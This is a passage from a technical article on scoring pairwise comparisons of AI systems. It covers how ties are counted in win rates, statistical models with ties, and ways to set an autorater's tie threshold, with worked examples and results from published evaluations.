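| Win share without ties | 260 / 440 | 59% | Left out |
| Win-or-tie rate | (260 + 60) / 500 | 64% | A full win |
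| Mean score | (350 − 340) / 500 | +0.02 | 0 on the seven-point scale |

Leaving ties out gives the same result as counting each tie as 0.59 of a win, which is A's win share on the untied comparisons. The difference from counting ties as half wins is small when ties are rare but can be large when they are common. If 490 of the 500 comparisons were ties and A won 8 of the other 10, A's win share without ties would be 80%, while its half-tie win rate would be 50.6%.

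The mean score shows almost no difference between the systems because A wins more often but B tends to win by more. Of A's 260 wins, 190 have a score of +1, while 120 of B's 180 wins have a score of −2 or −3. A's wins total 350 points and B's total 340. Even the sign of the mean depends on the points assigned to each rating. If "much better" counted as 4 points instead of 3, the mean would be −0.02.

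Both figures are correct. The win rate measures how often A is better, while the mean also includes the size of each difference. When the two conflict as much as they do here, readers need the full table of scores. Someone who can tolerate small flaws but not large ones might reasonably choose B.

### What the half-tie formula implies

Let w, d and l be A's shares of wins, ties (draws) and losses. The half-tie win rate, h, is:

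h = w + d/2

The three shares add up to 1, so d equals 1 − w − l. Substituting this into the formula gives:

h = w + (1 − w − l)/2 = 1/2 + (w − l)/2

The half-tie win rate is therefore one half plus half the net margin. A's net margin is 52% − 36%, or 16 percentage points, so its win rate is 8 points above 50%, or 58%. Any results with the same net margin give the same rate, so a system with 16% wins, 84% ties and no losses also has a half-tie win rate of 58%.

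When ties count as half wins, the two systems' win rates always add up to 100%. Here A's rate is 52% + 6%, or 58%, and B's is 36% + 6%, or 42%. Counting only wins gives 52% and 36%, which add up to 88%, and counting ties as full wins gives 64% and 48%, which add up to 112%. A reader who sees that A is as good or better on 64% of prompts might assume that B is as good or better on the other 36%, when the correct figure is 48%.

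Ties pull the half-tie rate towards 50%, because each tie counts as half a win. In the example, 12% of comparisons are ties and A wins 59.1% of the rest, so its half-tie rate is 0.12 × 50% + 0.88 × 59.1%, or 58%. If 60% of comparisons were ties and A still won 59.1% of the rest, the rate would be 53.6%.

The half-tie rate can also be read as a probability. If someone picks one of the 500 prompts at random and flips a fair coin to settle any tie, A has a 58% chance of winning. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard method for comparing two groups of measurements, uses the same quantity, comparing every member of one group with every member of the other and counting equal values as half.

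However, an autorater compares outputs for the same prompt, and the Mann–Whitney test ignores that pairing. Suppose A's outputs on two prompts score 5 and 7, and B's score 5 and 6. Matching by prompt gives A one tie and one win, a win rate of 75%. Comparing every output from A with every output from B gives two wins, one tie and one loss, a win rate of 62.5%. Evaluators with paired comparisons should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the result for each prompt.

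### How precise the win rate is

A different set of 500 prompts would have given a slightly different win rate. To estimate how different, give each comparison a value of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average value is h, and the average squared value is w + d/4, because 0.5 squared is a quarter. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance = w + d/4 − h²

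For A, this is 0.52 + 0.03 − 0.3364 = 0.2136. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0207. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 58% ± 4 percentage points for A's win rate, so chance in the selection of prompts is unlikely to explain its lead. By the same method, the mean score is +0.02 ± 0.14, which is consistent with no difference.

The variance can also be written as h(1 − h) − d/4, so ties make the interval narrower for a given h. An evaluator who treated A's 58% as 290 successes in 500 trials would get ± 4.3. The difference is small with 12% ties, but the system with 16% wins and 84% ties would have an interval of only ± 1.6 around the same 58%.

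The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the evaluator had graded 100 prompts five times each, the five results for a prompt would tend to agree, and the interval would be too narrow. In the worst case, where all five always match, the correct interval would be about ± 9. The evaluator can fix this by averaging the results for each prompt and calculating the interval from the variance of those 100 averages. The interval also accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for one-sided errors by the autorater.

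### The formula in published evaluations

The AI company Cohere gives the half-tie formula in *Command A* (2025), its technical report on the model of that name. Human annotators compared Command A with competing models on about 800 prompts. They rated one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or called a tie. Cohere merged the strong and slight preferences, then calculated the win rate by adding half the ties to the wins and dividing by the total number of comparisons.

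On the 350 general prompts, Command A's win rate against GPT-4o was 50.4%. For 350 independent comparisons, the 95% interval is at most about ± 5 points, and ties make it narrower, so the result is consistent with a small advantage for either model. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the win rate was 68.8%, which is far too high for chance to explain.

Cohere also calculated a win rate that used all five points of the scale and found that the models' ranking did not change. Other data could give a different result. For example, a weighted win rate for the 500 scores above could give A full credit for +3, none for −3 and equal steps in between. A's rate would be 50.3% instead of 58%, and a third system with a rate of 55% on both measures would move from below A to above it.

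Some evaluations avoid ties by using a second criterion to choose a winner. In Cohere's safety comparison, a panel of autoraters picked the safer response, or the higher-quality one if both were equally safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A, even though autoraters that checked each model's responses separately rated 80.0% of Claude's as safe and 70.4% of Command A's. Cohere attributes the contrast to the quality criterion. Counting equally safe responses as half a win for each model would have given a win rate based on safety alone.

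Counting ties as half wins instead of nothing can change a ranking. A system with 45 wins, 10 ties and 45 losses has a higher wins-only rate than one with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses (45% against 40%), but a lower half-tie rate (50% against 60%). Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, report both rates for AI systems that imitate US Supreme Court justices to help lawyers practise. Students of law, or of AI and law, judged which of two questions to a lawyer was more realistic, with the questions coming from eight AI simulators and the real justices.

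The two rates rank the nine systems in almost the same order. The only difference is that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each working from a prompt alone, tied for third on the wins-only rate with 62 wins each, while GPT-4o was ahead when ties counted as half wins.

Another choice affects the ranking more. Annotators could also mark both questions as bad, and Zhang and colleagues counted such a pair as a comparison but gave neither side any credit. The nine half-tie rates therefore average 42% instead of 50%. The last column of this table shows what happens if "both bad" counts as a tie, for four of the nine:

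| Source of the questions | Wins | Ties | Losses | Both bad | Wins-only rate | Published half-tie rate | "Both bad" as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 | 31 | 46 | 13 | 40.8% | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 26 | 41 | 23 | 40.8% | 49.3% | 56.9% |
| Real justices | 46 | 33 | 55 | 18 | 30.3% | 41.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o with search tools | 45 | 32 | 52 | 23 | 29.6% | 40.1% | 47.7% |

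Gemini moves ahead of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o with search tools moves ahead of the real justices. Either method is defensible. Giving no credit for "both bad" penalizes a system for bad questions, which matters to a lawyer who wants to practise, but the win rate no longer purely compares two systems. The gaps are also small given only 152 comparisons per system. An evaluator who offers a "both bad" option should report its share separately and state how the win rate treats it.

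Ties in this study also include pairs on which annotators chose opposite winners. These make up 22 of the 33 ties for the real justices' questions, so most of those ties came from disagreement rather than a shared view that the questions were equally realistic.

### Rating systems and models with ties

A win rate compares two systems. To rank more than two, evaluators often convert pairwise results into ratings, and rating methods also need a rule for ties.

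Elo, the rating system used in chess, predicts A's expected score from the two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After each game, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the size of the adjustment. The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the same values as in the half-tie rate. If A is rated 1600 and B 1400, A's expected score is 0.76. With K at 20, a draw lowers A's rating by about 5 points and raises B's by the same amount. A long-run score of 58% corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points.

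Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all results at once. It gives systems A and B positive strengths a and b, and the probability that A beats B is a / (a + b). The basic model has no ties, so the analyst has to handle them first. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simple methods. For the 500 comparisons, A's chance of beating B is 57.1% if each tie counts as a win for both systems, 58.0% if it counts as half a win for each, and 59.1% if ties are dropped. Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each system.

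Two older extensions predict ties directly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out both. In the Rao–Kupper model from 1967, the judge perceives the difference between two outputs with some random error and calls a tie when it falls below a threshold. The probabilities are:

- A wins: a / (a + c × b)
- B wins: b / (b + c × a)
- Tie: the remainder

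The tie parameter, c, is at least 1, and a larger value means more ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that the model is an ordered logit, a standard model for ordered answers, with cut-off points at equal distances on either side of zero. The tie parameter therefore closely resembles a tie threshold on the seven-point scale.

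Davidson's model from 1970 gives the three outcomes these relative weights, and dividing each by their total gives its probability:

- A wins: a
- B wins: b
- Tie: g × √(a × b)

Here g controls how common ties are. The model in effect separates whether there is a winner from which system wins. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, the ratio of A's wins to B's in Davidson's model always equals the ratio of their strengths, which is not true of the Rao–Kupper model.

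The difference is easy to see when each model is fitted to the 500 comparisons:

| Method | A's strength divided by B's | A's chance of winning if ties were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties as half wins | 1.381 | 58.0% |
| Rao–Kupper (c = 1.281) | 1.388 | 58.1% |
| Davidson (g = 0.277) | 1.444 | 59.1% |

For two systems, the Rao–Kupper model gives almost the same result as the half-tie rate, and Davidson's model gives exactly the win share without ties. But *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when all pairs of systems in a tournament meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks the systems in the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. Half-tie rates also give this order. The half-tie rate therefore loses little when comparing two systems or ranking a balanced tournament.

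The models are more useful for predicting how often systems will tie, but the evidence on how well they do this is mixed. Ameli and colleagues found that both had errors of more than 10% on ties in Chatbot Arena data. Letting the tie parameter vary with the systems involved, instead of using one value for all pairs, reduced the error about a hundredfold. In a comparison of machine-learning algorithms, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model* found that Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than the simple conversions. But Dadkhahi and colleagues beat majority voting with a version of Davidson's model that adjusts the chance of a tie for each pair according to how many of the repeated verdicts were ties.

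### Whether a tie means equal skill

Elo and similar systems treat a draw as evidence that two players are equally good, so a draw moves their ratings closer together. In both models with ties, a tie is also more likely the closer the systems are in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a draw between language models is better evidence about the prompt than about whether the models are equally good. A strong and a weak model will both answer an easy question well, and their responses may be nearly identical if the question has one correct answer.

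The researchers tested this on three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering about 160,000 comparisons of text, search and image models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Four rating systems, including Elo and Bradley–Terry, predicted each result from the current ratings, then used the result to update those ratings. If draws were good evidence of equal skill, ignoring them in the updates should have made the predictions worse.

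Ignoring draws when updating ratings made predictions slightly more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The average relative gain in accuracy ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed for online games, to 3.0% for Elo. On image tasks, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out the same number of results at random had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from making fewer updates.

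Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no connection with draws. Draws were less common only among the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, and only by 4% to 11%.

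This is good evidence that a draw is a weak sign of equal skill, but it doesn't show that the type of prompt explains most draws. Draws were more common only at the bottom of the two scales and less common on the most subjective prompts, while other ratings made little difference. The gains in prediction were also small, especially for rating systems other than Elo. The results of Ameli and colleagues suggest that it also matters which two systems are being compared.

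For a win rate on a fixed set of prompts, the main consequence is that adding easy prompts can change the result. Suppose the evaluator adds 100 very easy prompts to the 500 and all of them are ties. The systems are the same as before, but the summaries change:

| Measure | 500 prompts | With 100 more ties |
|---|---|---|
| Wins-only rate | 52% | 43% |
| Half-tie win rate | 58% | 57% |
| Win share without ties | 59% | 59% |
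| Win-or-tie rate | 64% | 70% |

A's half-tie rate falls while its win-or-tie rate rises. The new figures describe real users' experience better if those users ask that many easy questions, but they are misleading if the easy prompts were included only because they were convenient to collect. Publishing the shares of wins, ties and losses lets readers calculate every measure in the table.

### Why the opponent matters

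The gap between two systems' win rates depends on the baseline they are compared against. Suppose X is 1.5 times as strong as Y in the Bradley–Terry model, so X beats Y 60% of the time. Against a baseline as strong as Y, X wins 60% and Y wins 50%. Against a baseline 19 times as strong as Y, X wins 7.3% and Y wins 5%. The relative strength of X and Y is the same in both cases, but the gap between their win rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.3.

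In that example, the baseline changes the size of the gap but not the order. The order is guaranteed to stay the same across baselines only if preferences are transitive, so that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. Their main autorater was GPT-4-Turbo, and their win rates are averages of the probability it gave to each answer.

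GPT-4-Turbo, also one of the 20 models, had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, but the two did not do equally well against other models. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 72% and GPT-4o's was 68%. With Llama-3-70B as the baseline, GPT-4o was slightly ahead. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings.

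That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because closely matched models can swap ranks after a tiny shift in win rate. In the overall win rates, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On individual prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when all three models were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker autorater, the rate was above 20%. Position bias contributed, but some violations remained on prompts where response order did not affect the preferences.

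Giving the autorater a tie option increased both position bias and non-transitivity in this study, but Dadkhahi and colleagues found that it reduced position bias in newer models. Some apparent violations of transitivity that involve ties are reasonable, because A may be too close to B to separate, and B too close to C, while the difference between A and C is noticeable. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had newer autoraters judge how easy texts are to understand, found that most of their non-transitive results were of this kind.

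The choice of baseline still matters with more recent autoraters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used five autoraters to compare all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, then checked how well a ranking based on a single baseline matched the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the autorater, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. Correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking varied more, from 0.581 with the best baseline to 0.324 with o3.

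As a baseline, o3 is less informative than o3-mini because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts give no information about which of the others is better. Two models received different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3-mini, the most informative baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that to detect a model that does better on 55% of the prompts where the verdicts differ, an evaluator would need about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the baseline and about 1,010 with o3-mini. In a simulation at the average level of informativeness, using the strength of each preference as well as its direction reduced the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930.

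One recommendation for a long leaderboard is to use a baseline of middling quality. Xu and colleagues instead recommend comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86 after a correction for response length. An evaluator who only wants to know whether A is better than B should compare the two directly. If A wins 58% against last year's model and B wins 55%, those results are weak evidence that A would beat B.

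## Choosing the threshold for a tie

With the tie threshold at 0, system A beats system B in the example of 500 comparisons. Raising the threshold to 1 turns every "slightly better" into a tie, and raising it to 2 leaves only "much better" as a win. The scores stay the same, but the winner changes:

| Tie threshold (t) | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net margin | Half-tie win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
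| 0 | 52% | 12% | 36% | +16 points | 58% ± 4.1 |
| 1 | 14% | 62% | 24% | −10 points | 45% ± 2.7 |
| 2 | 4% | 88% | 8% | −4 points | 48% ± 1.5 |

None of the three 95% intervals includes 50%, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of prompts. Grading more prompts would only make the contradiction clearer. It arises because A wins more often than B but by smaller margins.

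The intervals also get narrower as the threshold rises, because every tie counts as half a win. Only 60 of the 500 comparisons behind the 48% ± 1.5 result still have a winner, even though it looks more precise than 58% ± 4.1.

### When the winner cannot change

The half-tie win rate is one half plus half the net margin, so A leads at a given threshold exactly when it has more wins than losses there. A therefore leads at every threshold if, for each t, scores above t are more common than scores below −t. On the seven-point scale, checking this takes three pairs of counts:

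- Scores above 2 against scores below −2: 20 against 40.
- Scores above 1 against scores below −1: 70 against 120.
- Scores above 0 against scores below 0: 260 against 180.

Only the last pair favours A, which the win rate at a single threshold cannot show. Suppose B's 180 wins had instead been 130 scores of −1, 40 of −2 and 10 of −3. A's win rate would still be 58% with t at 0, but 52% with t at 1 and 51% with t at 2, so A would lead at all three thresholds. At the highest threshold, A would have 20 wins against 10 losses, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

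The same counts explain why the mean score in the example is so close to zero. A score of +2 is a win with t at 0 and at 1, but a tie with t at 2. The size of any score is therefore the number of thresholds at which it produces a winner, and adding this up over all comparisons gives:

mean score = net margin at 0 + net margin at 1 + net margin at 2

For the 500 comparisons, this is 0.16 − 0.10 − 0.04, or +0.02. The mean is small because B's leads at the two higher thresholds almost cancel A's lead at the lowest. It is not evidence that the systems produce work of the same quality.

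The identity also covers scoring schemes with unequal steps. If a slight win is worth p₁ points, a plain "better" p₂ and a "much better" p₃, with the same points deducted for losses, then:

average points = p₁ × (net margin at 0) + (p₂ − p₁) × (net margin at 1) + (p₃ − p₂) × (net margin at 2)

If a stronger preference never earns fewer points than a weaker one, none of the three multipliers is negative. A system that leads at every threshold therefore has the higher average under any such scheme. When different systems lead at different thresholds, as they do here, the choice of points can determine which system has the higher average.

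### Rules that published evaluations have used

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), human annotators compared responses on the seven-point scale, and a model won only if its response was rated "better" or "much better". The paper does not specify how "slightly better" ratings were counted. If Meta treated them as ties, its threshold was 1, which would make B the winner of the 500 comparisons.

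Cohere, by contrast, merged slight and strong preferences for Command A, which amounts to a threshold of 0. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 Stanford project on simulating human feedback, also counted slight preferences in full. Both rules are defensible. Raters are most likely to disagree on slight preferences, which favours Meta's rule. But half of the scores in the example are +1 or −1, and a threshold of 1 discards all their information about which output was better.

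Other evaluations keep slight preferences but give stronger ones more weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the voting website of that name, describes an automatic test in which GPT-4-Turbo judged models' answers against GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 350 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. A significant win counted as three wins, any other win as one, and a tie as half a win. Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) explains that Arena-Hard scores its comparisons the same way.

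These tests use five possible answers, so an evaluator who applies the weights to a seven-point scale still has to choose the threshold at which a win counts as significant and gets triple weight. If both "better" and "much better" count as significant, A in the example has 190 + 3 × 70 = 400 weighted wins, B has 60 + 3 × 120 = 420, and A's win rate with ties as half wins is 48.9%. If only "much better" counts as significant, A has 300 weighted wins, B has 260, and A's win rate is 53.2%.

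*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark built from real users' requests, uses a tie threshold that depends on length. GPT-4-Turbo compares two responses and gives one of five answers. If the winner is only slightly better and is more than a set number of characters longer than the loser, the result becomes a tie. Strong wins are unaffected. This rule is meant to offset autoraters' tendency to prefer longer responses.

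The researchers tried limits of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, as well as no limit, and chose 500 because it correlated best with human ratings from Chatbot Arena. In the published figures, the rule brought almost no benefit. For the main version of the metric, across 14 models, the ordinary correlation rose from 0.973 without the rule to 0.976 with it, one rank correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974, and another stayed at 0.912. Those models differed widely in quality, so their order would have been hard to change.

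The rule can change the result of a close comparison much more easily, because it can apply mainly to one side. Suppose A tends to write longer answers, and half of its 190 slight wins exceed the limit while none of B's do. A would then have 165 wins, 155 ties and 180 losses, and its half-tie win rate would fall from 58% to 48.5%. This correction is right if the autorater preferred those answers only for their length, but it penalizes A for any useful content in the extra length. Evaluators who use such a rule should also report the result without it.

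### Setting the threshold to maximize agreement

Human labels can replace guesswork about where the threshold belongs. Deutsch and colleagues developed tie calibration for programs that score translations, which almost never give two translations exactly the same score. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every pair of translations that people have also scored, calculate the difference between the program's two scores.
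2. Start with a threshold of zero, so that only identical scores are ties, and calculate the share of pairs on which the program and people give the same result among win, tie and loss.
3. Raise the threshold to the next smallest difference in the data, which turns the pairs with that difference into ties, and calculate the share again.
4. Continue through all the differences and keep the threshold with the highest share.

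A seven-point comparison needs hardly any searching, because there are only three thresholds to try, plus the extreme case in which everything is a tie. Suppose people label 100 comparisons, and the autorater's scores on them have the same mix as the 500:

| Autorater's score | Human label: A wins | Human label: tie | Human label: B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
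| 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Exact agreement is 57% with t at 0, 58% with t at 1 and 42% with t at 2. Calling every comparison a tie would give 32%. Tie calibration therefore sets the threshold at 1, which beats 0 by one comparison out of 100. The two thresholds give different results only for the 50 comparisons with a score of +1 or −1. People called 21 of these ties and agreed with the autorater's winner on 20, so another sample of 100 could easily have favoured a threshold of 0.

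The threshold affects the win rate far more than it affects agreement. Moving it from 0 to 1 lowers A's win rate, with ties counted as half a win, from 58% to 45%, while human labels give 51%. Agreement counts every mistake equally, but a mistake can raise or lower the win rate depending on which system it favours. The threshold with the highest agreement can therefore give a win rate further from the human one than another threshold would.

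Real data can be just as indecisive. *ReFigBench* compared its autorater with all 4,270 human annotations, including ties, at three cut-offs on its 100-point scale:

| Largest difference counted as a tie | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 51.2% | 0.25 |
| 2 points | 52.6% | 0.28 |
| 5 points | 50.9% | 0.26 |

Agreement with the human judgements differs by less than two percentage points between the best and worst cut-offs. It is low at all of them because the autorater is poor at recognizing ties. Judging from the published percentages, the autorater matched only about 20 of the 1,280 human ties with the cut-off at 0. Higher cut-offs match more of them but also turn correctly chosen winners into ties, and the two effects nearly cancel.

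*ReFigBench* chose a threshold of two points mainly for other reasons. When scores differed by less than that, the autorater's choice of winner was close to chance. Its scores for the same slide also varied by about three points between runs, which is a good reason to treat small differences as ties, but not to choose two points specifically. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 4.2, so a threshold based on repeatability alone would be higher than two. But a higher threshold would discard some information, since the autorater still did somewhat better than chance on differences between two and five points.

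Tie calibration can also make a useless grader look accurate. In the 2022 English–German translation dataset that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of pairs were tied in the human scores, so a program that called every pair a tie reached 53.4% accuracy. The best metric reached 60.5% after calibration. Another metric, REUSE, had a slightly negative correlation with the human scores, yet calibration raised its accuracy from 31.9% to 53.4%, the same as calling everything a tie. Evaluators should publish this all-ties baseline next to the calibrated figure.

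### Whether a threshold transfers to new data

An evaluator who sets the tie threshold on one labelled sample and uses it on later comparisons assumes that it transfers. Deutsch and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating BLEURT-20, a program that scores translations, on data from one year's translation competition and applying the threshold to another year's. For English–German, the best thresholds for 2021 and 2022 differed by only 0.03, and using the other year's threshold changed accuracy by about 2% in relative terms.

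For Chinese–English, the threshold did not transfer in either direction. On the 2021 data, calling pairs ties brought almost no gain, so the best threshold was close to zero. The researchers suspect this is because human raters tied only 23% of pairs in 2021, compared with 41% in 2022. They did not test that explanation, but it fits how the method works, since each extra tie is more likely to be a mistake when ties are rare.

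Tie rates also differ between pairs of systems. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 votes that picked a winner on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% among pairs that were almost evenly matched. The correlation between the tie rate and the size of the winner's lead was −0.575. Tang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation in Arena votes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a threshold calibrated on a strong and a weak system may be too low for two closely matched ones, which is another reason to label outputs from the two systems being compared.

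Deutsch and colleagues avoid the transfer problem by calibrating on the test data. This is reasonable for their purpose of comparing scoring programs fairly, with each at its best threshold. It is riskier for a win rate, because an evaluator who calibrates on the same comparisons used to compute it can see which system each threshold favours.

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, compared GPT-4 and two text-similarity measures with human ratings on 20 kinds of task. They set one threshold for each measure across all tasks. If people gave every answer to a task the same score, a separate threshold for that task could grow to cover the whole scale and still appear perfect. This was a real risk in their data, because every answer to one task had received the lowest human rating. A pooled threshold prevents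 this but ignores real differences between tasks.

GPT-4 needed no threshold above 0 in that study. It rated answers from 1 to 3, a scale short enough that ties are common, and its ratings tied on 52% of pairs, close to the 56% for human ratings. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference answer on a continuous scale, tied on only 10% of pairs and needed a threshold of 0.133.

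Different autoraters can also need different thresholds on the same data. On the English–German translations, the best threshold was 4 points for a grader built on GPT-4 and 15 points for one built on GPT-3.5. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* nevertheless recommends asking each autorater for a graded answer and applying one stated rule to all of them, so that nobody can tune the threshold to favour a particular autorater. It also proves that an autorater can detect more at its chosen threshold than a rival does and still be worse when both are compared across all thresholds.

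Setting a separate threshold for each autorater accounts for differences in how they use the scale, while using one threshold for all of them limits the evaluator's freedom to pick a threshold that gives a convenient result. Comparing the autoraters at every threshold avoids having to choose between the two approaches.

### Matching the human tie rate

A simpler method is to choose the threshold at which the autorater calls ties about as often as people do. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check an autorater that scores long research reports. Experts ranked three reports on the same question, with ties allowed, and the researchers converted each ranking into three pairwise results. They then chose the threshold that brought the autorater's share of ties closest to the experts' share, taking the smallest when several fitted equally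 well.

With that threshold, the autorater agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement between experts would be 82.9% with half credit when only one of them calls a tie. The rule as stated cannot produce that figure, because half credit on all the remaining 45% of pairs would raise agreement to 77.5% at most. The calculation must either have used a more generous rule or contain an error.

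Matching the tie rate requires only the overall share of human ties, so people and the autorater can grade different items, although the items should be of the same kind. Matching also inflates the reported agreement less than tie calibration does, because it doesn't choose the threshold to maximize agreement.

Choosing a threshold that matches the human tie rate doesn't ensure that people and the autorater call the same comparisons ties. If each called 32% of comparisons ties at random, they would agree on a tie in about 10% of comparisons. The human tie rate may also be a poor target, because some human ties result from disagreement between raters and the instructions affect how often people use the middle answer.

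On a coarse scale, there may be no threshold that brings the autorater's number of ties close to the human number. In the sample of 100 comparisons above, people called 32 ties, while the autorater produces 12 with t at 0 and 62 with t at 1. Because 12 is closer to 32, this method chooses a threshold of 0, and A wins. Tie calibration chose a threshold of 1 from the same labels, and B won. An evaluator who has tried both methods could therefore report whichever winner they prefer and truthfully describe the threshold as based on human data.

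### Deciding in advance what difference matters

The evaluator can also base the threshold on the decision that the result will inform. Medical statisticians do this in generalized pairwise comparisons, a method that Marc Buyse described in 2010. They compare each patient who received a treatment with each patient who did not, and decide beforehand how large a difference must be to count as a win. If the minimum is two months of survival, living one month longer does not count as a win. The result is the share of pairs that favour the treatment minus the share that favour the control, the same calculation as the net margin.

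An evaluator can set the threshold before collecting any data, based on the smallest difference that matters for the decision. This requires no human labels, and the threshold cannot depend on which model wins. The evaluator must also state what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to pay for a more expensive model might care only about differences that customers would notice. A team choosing between two versions that cost the same has reason to count every slight improvement, as long as the preferences are reliable.

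A score of +1, or "slightly better", doesn't represent a fixed difference in quality. One autorater may give it for a missing comma and another for a missing paragraph. The evaluator can show intended users some pairs that scored +1, without the score, and ask whether the difference would affect their choice. If it rarely would, a threshold of 1 is clearly justified. This check needs only a few dozen pairs, which should come from outside the final test so that the users' answers can't depend on which system benefits.

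A high threshold needs this kind of justification more than a low one does. Raising the threshold eventually turns every comparison into a tie, so the half-tie rate usually ends up moving towards 50%. This can make systems look more alike than they are, which matters for any claim that two outputs are of comparable quality.

### Half-points from grading both orders

Averaging the scores from both orders produces half-points, so the possible thresholds are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The mean score is half the sum of the net margins at these six thresholds, because the thresholds are now half a point apart.

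An average of +0.5 can represent quite different verdicts. The table shows four pairs of scores, signed so that positive favours A. The last column shows the result of another method, which converts each score to a win, tie or loss before averaging the two.

| Scores in the two orders | Average | Result with t at 0 | Result with t at 0.5 | Average of two separate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and 0 | +0.5 | Win | Tie | 0.75 |
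| +2 and −1 | +0.5 | Win | Tie | 0.5 |
| +3 and −1 | +1 | Win | Win | 0.5 |
| +1 and +1 | +1 | Win | Win | 1 |

*LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, averages the win, tie or loss from each order. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as three quarters of a win, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether half a point is enough for a win. A reversal always counts as half a win, even if the autorater was much more confident in one order. Averaging the scores instead keeps that information but needs a rule for half-points.

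Yorke measured how much the rule affects stability. GPT-4.1 compared answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. It graded each pair in both orders on a scale from −2 to +2, and Yorke ran the same setup three times at temperature 0. When half-points counted as wins, two runs differed on whether the result was a win, tie or loss for 21.2% of prompts. When half-points counted as ties, the rate was 19.3%.

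The improvement is small because a higher threshold only moves the boundary. Prompts with an average of 0.5 no longer switch between a tie and a win when the average drops to 0, but those with an average of 1 now become ties when it drops to 0.5. Yorke also measured how often a rerun changed the result, according to the size of the average in a separate run, with half-points as wins:

| Size of the average score | Results that changed on a rerun |
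|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and the autorater reversed the winner on only 2.0% of prompts. Changes in the two directions were almost equally common, so the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed between 52.8 and 54.0. This instability is therefore tolerable for estimating the win rate, but it makes the individual results unsuitable for training a model or finding regressions. Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models, so such changes would probably be less common for systems further apart.

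These figures weakly support treating half-points as ties when individual results matter. The study had almost no human or reference labels, so the figures do not show which rule is more accurate. If the evaluator has labels, it is worth giving half-points a separate row in the table of scores against human labels, since they made up about 30% of prompts in Yorke's data.

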